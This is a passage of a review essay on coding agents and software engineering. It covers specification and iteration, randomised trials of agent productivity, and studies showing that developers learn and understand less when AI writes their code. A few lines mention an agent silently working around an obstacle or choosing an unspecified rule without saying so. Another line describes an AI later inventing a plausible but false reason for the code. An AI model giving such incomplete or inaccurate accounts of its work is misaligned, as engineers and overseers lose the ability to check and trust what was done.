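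Parnas and Clements still wanted good documents. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise their advice, documentation should present the system as if its designers had worked rationally, and also record the alternatives they rejected and why. People can write this tidy account once they have learned what the design should be, but a specification for an agent has to be written before most of that learning happens.

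In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, Dave Thomas (2025) applies the same criticism to AI. He recalls that sequential projects passed a description from phase to phase, so a small oversight at the start grew at each step and was discovered only at the end. He cites a 1995 Standish Group report in which almost a third of projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. The Agile Manifesto of 2001 responded by calling for small steps with feedback after each one. Thomas fears that companies that replace programmers with AI will repeat the old mistake, because people will again ask for something they haven't understood and then build on the result. The Standish figures don't show that incomplete plans caused the failures, but they are consistent with Parnas and Clements's account.

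The best reply to this argument is that building software used to take much longer. When a team needed six months to turn a specification into a program, an error in the specification could waste most of that time. If an agent needs an hour, the engineer can build from an imperfect plan, check the result, correct the plan and build again. In the refund case, she tries a foreign order on the first version and sees which exchange rate the agent chose. She asks finance, adds the answer and a test to the specification, discards the code and starts a new run. Each run is in implementer mode, but the project is iterative, as critics of sequential development wanted.

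Some people already work this way. One practitioner interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that "the more you create", the better you know what you want to create. Staff at METR described something similar in March 2026, after a game about working with agents much stronger than those available then. Instead of developing ideas for days, players had a first version built within a couple of hours and then revised it. But when a task was near the limit of the agents' abilities, players spent all their time checking the work. The game was an exercise in imagination and measured nothing, but this need for checking is the weak point of the reply.

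Rebuilding takes little effort only if checking the result does too. A new run can produce another 900 changed lines, and the agent may make different choices where the plan leaves decisions open. The engineer can't assume that behaviour she checked in the old version has survived unless a test covers it. A quick trial also can't reveal some problems that appear later. For example, a bank may reverse a payment weeks after the refund, when the shop has already processed thousands of real orders with the new code.

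The designers Parnas and Clements described learned about obstacles by running into them. When a coding agent discovers that the old refund function cancels the whole payment, it can work around the problem and continue. The engineer learns about it only if the agent mentions it or she finds it in the code. Using an agent therefore addresses the objection about cost better than the objection about knowledge. She can recover some of that knowledge by telling the agent to keep a list of every choice the specification didn't settle, and by reading that list before the code.

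### A controlled comparison of an assistant and an agent

Chen and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2025 and published it at CHI 2026, a leading human-computer interaction conference. Their 20 participants were students, but three quarters of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used GitHub Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. Each participant worked on two tasks of the same type for 40 minutes each, using Copilot for one and OpenHands, an open-source agent, for the other, in random order.

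The tasks involved collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and participants using Copilot could choose among several models of similar ability.

| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
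| Participant's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The difference in correct solutions was statistically significant, although the percentages amount to only 5 and 12 people. The times are harder to compare because they leave out everyone who failed. Nobody solved either of the data problems with Copilot, so its average time covers a different mix of tasks. OpenHands also saved time on routine work by installing the right software versions itself, whereas participants using Copilot spent a good deal of time on this before they could run anything.

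The agent thus halved the time people had to spend working, but the work didn't get finished any sooner. Whether this is a benefit depends on what people do while they wait. Chen and colleagues suggest working on something else, but one participant described just sitting there.

Participants found the work less mentally demanding with OpenHands and felt able to do things they couldn't have done before. However, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and the average answer was 2.45 on a scale where 1 strongly favoured Copilot and 3 was neutral. This result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), and the study didn't test how well participants actually understood the output. One participant said Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Despite getting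 better results with OpenHands, participants tended to prefer Copilot for future use.

The study's most important limit for choosing between the two modes is that the researchers wrote the tasks, and participants typically copied the descriptions into whichever tool they were using. The study therefore compares two ways of carrying out a plan and can't show whether working closely with AI would have produced a better one. The participants were also new to agents, and people with more practice may write better instructions and notice more in the results. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so today's agents would probably solve many of these tasks alone. That would widen the gap in correct solutions, but it wouldn't by itself give engineers a better understanding of code they hadn't written.

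### Newer evidence on speed

A different trial from the same period, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made developers slower. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects they were working on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

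These developers knew their code very well and their projects had high standards, so they had less to gain from an agent than someone new to a project, and more reason to correct its output. They could use the tools however they liked, so the trial doesn't separate co-developer mode from implementer mode. Its most durable finding may be the gap between perceived and measured speed, since later claims about speed often rely on what developers report.

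METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its results unreliable. METR estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither interval rules out AI having no effect.

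The true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much faster.

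Data from Microsoft support this. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. Over the next four months, they merged about 24% more pull requests than the study's model predicted from the output of engineers who used neither tool. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is an estimate of what command-line agents added to older AI tools. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

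Improvement from one model to the next is easier to measure, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them speed up the same program. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This was a small pilot with one task, which had the kind of clear numerical goal that suits agents well.

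*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the research, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. It concludes that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every setting.

Faster coding also doesn't fully translate into more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. InfoQ cites a similar pattern in data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but spent 91% more time on review.

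## What engineers learn from work done with AI

Most reviewers learned to recognise faults in code partly by making similar ones and tracking them down. This is skill formation, which means gaining abilities that carry over to new tasks. Comprehension is narrower and means knowing what a particular piece of code does and why it works that way. After a good explanation, an engineer may understand the refund code and its fault but still be unable to find a similar fault in the voucher code.

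### Why getting stuck can help

Suppose the engineer working on refunds has never written asynchronous code, in which a program starts a slow job, such as a request to a bank, and does other work while it waits. She writes an asynchronous Python function to send a refund and calls it. The program marks the refund as sent, but the bank never receives it. Python prints a warning that a "coroutine" was never awaited. She looks this up and learns that calling an asynchronous function in Python only prepares the work, and that she needs to put "await" before the call to carry it out. She adds it, and the refund arrives in the test account.

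In her first attempt, she assumed that calling a function always runs it. The failure contradicted that belief, and she had to correct it to fix the program. A month later, a colleague's program marked an email as sent, but nobody had received it. She had to recall what she had learned, which made it easier to recall again. If an AI had written the refund function correctly, she would have had working code but kept her mistaken belief.

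Psychologists have studied why the slower route might teach more. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people read a pair of words such as "rapid" and "fast", or see "rapid" and the letter "f" and produce the second word. People remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read, an advantage known as the generation effect.

Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011) uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Recalling facts, monitoring one's own work and correcting errors feel like struggle, but they are part of how people learn, so an assistant that takes them over may also take away the learning. Good performance during practice is a poor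 guide to learning, which Fan defines as the change that remains after a delay and under new conditions.

A difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it and learns something relevant by doing so. An engineer who spends an afternoon tracking down a mistyped file path learns little about asynchronous programming. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds of a student revising their work were about three times as high with direct instructions as with questions for reflection, because novices often didn't know what to do with the questions. AI could therefore help people learn if it removed only the difficulties that they can't overcome or that teach them nothing relevant.

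### An experiment with 52 developers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when programmers learn something new with an AI assistant available. They ran the study at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance developers. All of them used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior.

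After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Shen and Tamkin gave a randomly chosen half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Shen and Tamkin told participants that a quiz would follow, but also to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

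Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points. It tested debugging, reading code, and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they didn't want to penalise syntax errors that an AI or a web search would fix in seconds.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the quiz, although Shen and Tamkin's headline figure is 17%. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without in the text of its account, but about 50% and 65% in its chart. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

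Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. AI did help more people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

In a pilot with 20 people, AI had saved a significant amount of time, and the gap in quiz scores had been even larger. Shen and Tamkin noticed that people without AI were struggling with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main study. With those hints, AI no longer gave a clear advantage in speed. In the first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, which many classroom studies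 can't do.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The recordings suggest an explanation. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. People without AI also ran into far more errors specific to Trio, including the missing "await" from the refund example, and the quiz tested the ideas behind those errors.

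### What people asked the assistant for

Participants with AI used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
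| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These figures suggest that staying involved through back-and-forth with the AI, as engineers do in co-developer mode, isn't enough to protect learning. The people who debugged by repeatedly asking the AI sent five to 15 messages each, and they were the slowest group and learned the least. Across all participants with AI, the number of messages had no clear relationship with quiz scores. But the larger the share of someone's messages that asked for debugging, the lower they tended to score (*r* = −0.41,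 *p* = 0.043).

People who asked the AI how Trio worked scored well, whether or not it also wrote their code, while those who asked only for working code scored badly, even if they exchanged many messages to get it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so people probably don't learn from the physical work of coding.

The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it worked almost exactly like the delegators until the code was finished. If their result held up in a larger group, that would be encouraging for implementer mode, because an engineer can also ask questions about an agent's finished work. But even the better patterns seem to have preserved learning without adding to it. The 12 people who used them averaged about 69%, close to the average for people who had no AI.

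The patterns don't deserve much weight, partly because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming would find it easier to ask a good question about it, while someone who was lost would be more likely to paste in one error message after another. Confusion may therefore have caused the repeated debugging rather than resulted from it. The groups are also tiny. If one of the four debuggers had scored 40 percentage points higher, the group's average would have risen from 24% to 34%. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and the scores.

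The main comparison is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to AI at random. However, participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, such a result doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill, or that disengagement caused the lower scores. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since people can take part even less. This is plausible, but their experiment tested only a chat assistant.

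### Making people explain the code

To find out whether asking for explanations causes learning, researchers have to decide which participants ask for them. Sankaranarayanan (2026) came close to doing this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, a study of 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. All knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular framework for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses.

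A third of them worked without AI. Another third used Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, and could insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one click. The rest had the same tools, but before they could insert any code they had to explain how it worked. A second AI model judged the explanation and asked guiding questions if it was too shallow. On average, participants needed 2.4 attempts to pass.

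Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's program. When a student added a course, it appeared on the screen even if the server hadn't saved it, and it vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair this:

| Group | Score of the finished application | Building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
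| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups used the same model and built applications of similar quality, but many more people in the group that had to explain the code could repair theirs. That group still finished well ahead of the group without AI. This difference in repair success is stronger evidence than the six patterns, because participants didn't choose whether to explain the code.

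But the test favoured the explainers. Each time, they had to explain, among other things, how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application tracks. The planted fault was in a state update, so they had already practised explaining the part that later broke. Everyone also repaired their own program immediately after building it, so the test measured their understanding of that program as well as their skill. The experiment can't show whether the explainers would have done better on a different program a month later.

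Trials outside programming mostly support the idea that people learn more with AI when they do more of the thinking themselves. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Written advice on how to learn with AI raised scores in one experiment. In another, it led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

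One of the six was a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. Fan reports that students who used an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm depended on how the tool responded.

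### Students learning to program

The 52 developers took their quiz straight away. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also tested students after a delay. They gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. The students with ChatGPT got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but lower scores on a quiz about the tasks (41% against 53%). When both groups retook the quiz two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

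The gap had already formed by the end of the session, and the students with ChatGPT didn't forget any faster after that. One possible cause is that they spent less time with the material, averaging 16 minutes on the tasks while the others averaged 24. Part of the quiz tested whether students remembered details of their own solutions, which is different from being able to solve a new problem.

Other trials with programming learners found no harm, and a few found hints of a benefit. Contractor and Reyes converted three of them to a common scale. Bassner and colleagues gave students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, an AI tutor, or no AI. Students with either tool did better on the exercise than those without AI, but scored almost the same on a later test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues followed 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions of Python. Lehmann and colleagues ran two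 laboratory experiments with German university students.

| Trial | Learners | Difference on a test without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | −0.74 immediately |
| Bergh and colleagues | 55 students | −0.71 immediately, −0.77 after two days |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 students | −0.01 with ChatGPT, −0.07 with the tutor |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 children | −0.05 immediately, +0.41 after a week |
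| Lehmann and colleagues | 107 and 69 students | +0.25 and +0.42 |

None of the positive figures is clearly distinguishable from zero. The trials also differ too much for a simple count of positive and negative results to be very informative, but they do show that using AI does not always make people learn less.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants. On average, AI raised exam results slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the ten studies let students with AI keep using it in the exam, and this difference explained a significant part of the variation between studies. An exam taken with AI measures what the student and the tool can do together,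 so the average of 0.14 partly reflects AI use during the exam rather than what students learned.

Contractor and Reyes found a clearer gain in their own experiment, though it involved writing essays rather than code. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn and write about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher on another a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. The 9% who only had it write for them lost their advantage within a week, but they were few and had chosen to work that way.

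The instructions may explain part of why AI helped these students and harmed the developers learning Trio. Contractor and Reyes told students to approach the task as they would a college assignment, and paid them partly for how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked for speed. One participant in that study's AI group said they had become lazy and read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Because software companies have deadlines, their working conditions probably resemble the second study's more often than the first's.

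Prior knowledge may matter as well. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), Lehmann and colleagues report that AI helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. Students who used it in place of practice exercises covered more topics, while those who used it as a tutor understood the topics better. Autor and colleagues found a similar division in a longer trial with professionals. They gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months and then tested them without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the assistant. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly.

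There is little evidence on how programmers' skills develop over years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs that they practised with AI, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI practice gained slightly less skill, as measured by their contest ratings. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger had a smaller gain, by about 6% of the average gain.

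However, Yao found no clear loss among users who also took part in elite contests that ban AI. They may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it, or the qualifying rounds may have kept out the people AI had harmed. Yao also had to infer who was using AI from patterns in their submissions, and those patterns could have other causes.

Teachers may be able to allow AI and still protect learning. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that let students use AI but interviewed them about their code. Their exam scores didn't differ significantly from those of earlier classes. The course also made other changes, including how it used class time, so this result can't be attributed to the interviews alone.

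### Does anyone still need to know this?

The Trio experiment is relevant throughout software engineers' careers because they keep meeting new libraries and systems. The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted in InfoQ (2026), thinks the experiment shows only "how AI use impacts learning things that are new to you", which is a fair description. An engineer might object more broadly that if an agent can write correct Trio code, she has no more reason to memorise the library than a modern programmer has to memorise machine instructions.

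Shen and Tamkin partly agree with the broader objection. They expect remembering syntax to become less important than designing whole systems. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI-written code, and they left out code writing. The largest gap was in debugging, which is worrying if engineers will write less code and check more.

A reviewer can catch the double refund of €40 without remembering the command that locks a payment's record, but she needs to know that another request can run between the check and the refund. Otherwise, she may see nothing wrong with the code. People learn this sort of thing by writing programs that do several jobs at once and seeing them go wrong.

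The comparison with machine instructions is also incomplete, because an agent has to make decisions that a compiler doesn't. A compiler turns ordinary code into machine instructions by following the rules of the language. An agent has to decide what the programmer wanted whenever the specification leaves that open, so somebody has to be able to recognise a bad decision in the result.

Still, the experiment measured these skills only in part. Some of the quiz questions were about how Trio behaves, such as what happens to a task when another task it started fails. An AI can answer such questions in seconds. The result is a reason to worry about engineers' ability to check code, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether people with higher scores were better at finding faults in code that used another library, or in code that an AI had written.

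### Learning to specify and direct

An engineer who hands work to agents also practises noticing open decisions, describing behaviour through examples, dividing work into parts she can test, and judging whether an agent's report is believable. Writing the refund specification made her ask finance about exchange rates, and she may remember to ask that question on the next project. The psychology of learning applies here too, as long as she writes the specification herself, because she produces very little if she only skims an agent's draft.

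She also gets less feedback than someone who writes code. A programmer who forgets "await" sees the program fail within seconds. But if she forgets to specify what happens to disputed payments, the agent may choose a sensible rule without mentioning it, and she never finds out that she left a gap. If it chooses a bad one, the shop may discover the problem months later, when she is working on something else. Having the agent list its assumptions would help her learn as well as check the work, because she could compare the list with what she had thought of.

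There is some evidence that people can learn to use AI better. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction improved the prompts students wrote to help them learn, in a randomised trial in an introductory programming course. But writing a good request for an explanation is a much smaller skill than specifying a payment system. Fan says data from over four million AI conversations show that AI use is "rewarded by experience". This could mean that people improve with practice, or that people who get good results are more likely to keep using AI.

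Teachers have begun to build exercises in directing agents. In *AgentForge* (2026), 37 students in an advanced software engineering course took on the roles in a team of coding agents. They planned tasks, wrote a fix, reviewed code and ran tests, and then watched how the other agents used their work. The exercise took one class session, which is too short to show whether such practice makes anyone a better engineer.

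It is also unclear how well people can learn to direct agents without having built software themselves. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, expert knowledge was associated with success, but it came from developers who had already worked on the same projects. A convincing test would have one group of new engineers spend several months only specifying and reviewing software, while a second group also wrote and debugged code. Both groups would then direct agents on an unfamiliar project with hidden faults, and researchers would count the faults each group found.

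## How well engineers understand the code they submit

An engineer can be good at asynchronous programming but unable to explain why her own refund code restores the voucher before refunding the card. She needs to understand the code when it breaks, when a tax rule changes, or when a colleague asks what deleting a function would do.

Researchers used to assume that programmers understood the code they had written. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, examined a review of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that measured how well people understood their own code. The question matters more now because engineers can submit code they have neither written nor read closely.

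### What Naur thought documents leave out

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. In this sense, people who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

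Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. Members of the first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

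In Naur's view, programmers know three things that documents can't fully convey: which part of the real world each part of the program deals with, why each part is the way it is, and which existing feature a requested change resembles and where it belongs. In the refund case, the engineer knows that the voucher comes first because the finance team feared that customers would turn gift vouchers into cash. If the shop later introduces store credit, she will recognise that it behaves like a voucher and extend the same calculation. A newcomer might write a second calculation, which would work until someone changed only one of them.

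Naur thought that no document could contain all of this, because people recognise such similarities without being able to state rules for them. He said a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He considered rebuilding the theory from documents alone strictly impossible, and advised a new team to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

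That is a very strong conclusion to draw from the compiler and one other case, both of which Naur knew from his own experience or from people involved. The compiler case shows that good documents weren't enough for one capable team, but not that better documents, or a better way of searching them, would also have failed.

### Asking an AI to explain the code

The second group had to find the relevant passages themselves. An engineer today can ask an agent to read the whole project and explain it, and keep asking until she understands the answer. If that works, it may not matter much whether she understood the code when she submitted it.

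Explanations from AI can help engineers understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that places short explanations next to code an AI has just written. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary chatbot in the editor. Both groups had AI, so the difference came from how the tool presented its explanations. Ivie's users could read them without first having to think of the right question, which an engineer using a chatbot may never ask.

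Some writers reject Naur's view altogether. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory has to be kept mainly in the code, because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next. People can also inspect knowledge kept in code, and machines can run and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies more on prose, arguing that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively.

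An AI is better able to replace the author's memory of what the code does than of why it was written that way. A good agent can probably work out from the code what happens when two refund requests arrive together, and do so faster than the author would remember it. The code also shows that the voucher comes first, but not that the reason was finance's worry about gift vouchers. The AI can report that reason if somebody wrote it down, but otherwise it can only guess.

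The exchange rate is a harder case because the agent, not a person, chose which rate to use. A year later, an AI may give a sensible business reason for using today's rate, even though there was none. The engineer can't tell this explanation from a true one unless she knows how the code was written.

Agents challenge Naur most seriously on the third kind of knowledge, how to fit a change into an existing design. An agent can compare a proposed change with every file in the project, and might well have noticed the facilities that the second group overlooked. But somebody still has to decide whether store credit should follow the voucher rule, which depends on the rule's purpose. The reply to Naur is therefore strongest for projects whose teams record their reasons, and weakest where an agent made choices that nobody noticed.

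### Testing people on their own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured what people know about code immediately after making it with AI. They analysed data from 54 computer science students at two American colleges, who averaged about five years of coding experience. Each student built a small web game called zic-zac-zoe, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing two symbols at a time on a five-by-five board, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was.

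Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the students to one of two AI tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, summarised its changes, and let the student accept or reject them. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only brief advice or generic snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets.

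The students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. An AI model then marked each game against 15 requirements, and its marks on a sample matched one researcher's almost perfectly. The students with the agent met more requirements and finished sooner.

Next came 12 questions about the student's own code, which students answered without looking at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Another AI model adapted the questions to each student's program. Those who had used the agent did much worse overall (*p* < 0.002). The gap between the groups was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. It varied a lot with the kind of question:

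| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The second row has the largest gap. Students who used the agent scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two snippets, so they could barely recognise their own code. This matters less than it may seem, because both snippets do the same thing and an engineer can look up which one she used. The third row is more worrying because it concerns what the code is for. The groups' scores were almost equal on the last row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

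The difference in comprehension wasn't visible in the games. Among students with the chatbot, those who scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz also built better games. Among students with the agent, quiz scores didn't predict the quality of the game but did predict how well the student understood it. A manager who sees only finished work may therefore have trouble telling which engineers can explain theirs.

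### Why the extension scores were similar

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to colour the symbols, add a reset button, and let players win by occupying the four corners. Everyone used the restricted chatbot this time, so nobody could hand the coding over to it.

Although the students who had built their game with the agent understood their code less, they scored about 4 percentage points higher, after allowing for the earlier quiz. The confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so there was no clear difference between the groups, though they may not have been equal.

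Balepur and colleagues explain this with a statistical model that divides the difference into parts. Students with the agent started from better games, which raised their scores on the extension task by about 18 points. They also understood their games less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. The remaining 6 or 7 points could easily be chance. A student whose game already detected full rows and columns only had to add the corners but first had to find the detection code, while a student who had written that code knew where it was but might have had to repair it first.

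The researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the students' level of comprehension, so some students may have been better at both answering questions and extending programs for reasons the quiz didn't measure. It is still plausible that understanding the code helped students extend it. If so, better models may not solve the problem, as some engineers expect them to. A better model provides a better starting point, but not understanding the code could also cause more difficulty on a larger program or months later.

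### What the agent's users did differently

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how students worked with the agent. They grouped the prompts and review habits, and averaged the comprehension scores of everyone who used each one:

| Habit | Students | Comprehension | Earlier quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Copied the requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
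| Reported faults for it to fix | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Restated requirements in terms of the code | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| Sent another prompt, accepting edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Many students appear in several rows, and the groups are small. Students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on the earlier quiz, so this habit explains at most part of their advantage. Even these students scored below the chatbot group's average, which is about 84% if the four kinds of question are weighted equally.

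The prompting figures are a little more persuasive because quiz scores were similar across those rows. A student has to know which element or function a requirement involves to restate it in terms of the code, but not to copy it. The low score of students who asked for explanations counts against the idea that AI can explain code on request, but there were only six of them, and a typical request was to explain the whole project. In the experiment with the Trio library, people who asked more specific questions about concepts scored well.

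Students also understood their games better when the agent's code was shorter and had fewer comments. But some said that comments had helped them find where to add new features. One of them added that the code as a whole was still hard to understand because that student hadn't fully reviewed it.

Students who had used the agent rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings matched the test results fairly well. They knew they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Even students who had worked only with the chatbot rated their wish to use an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. One student rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run. Warning people that they will understand less may therefore change their behavior very little.

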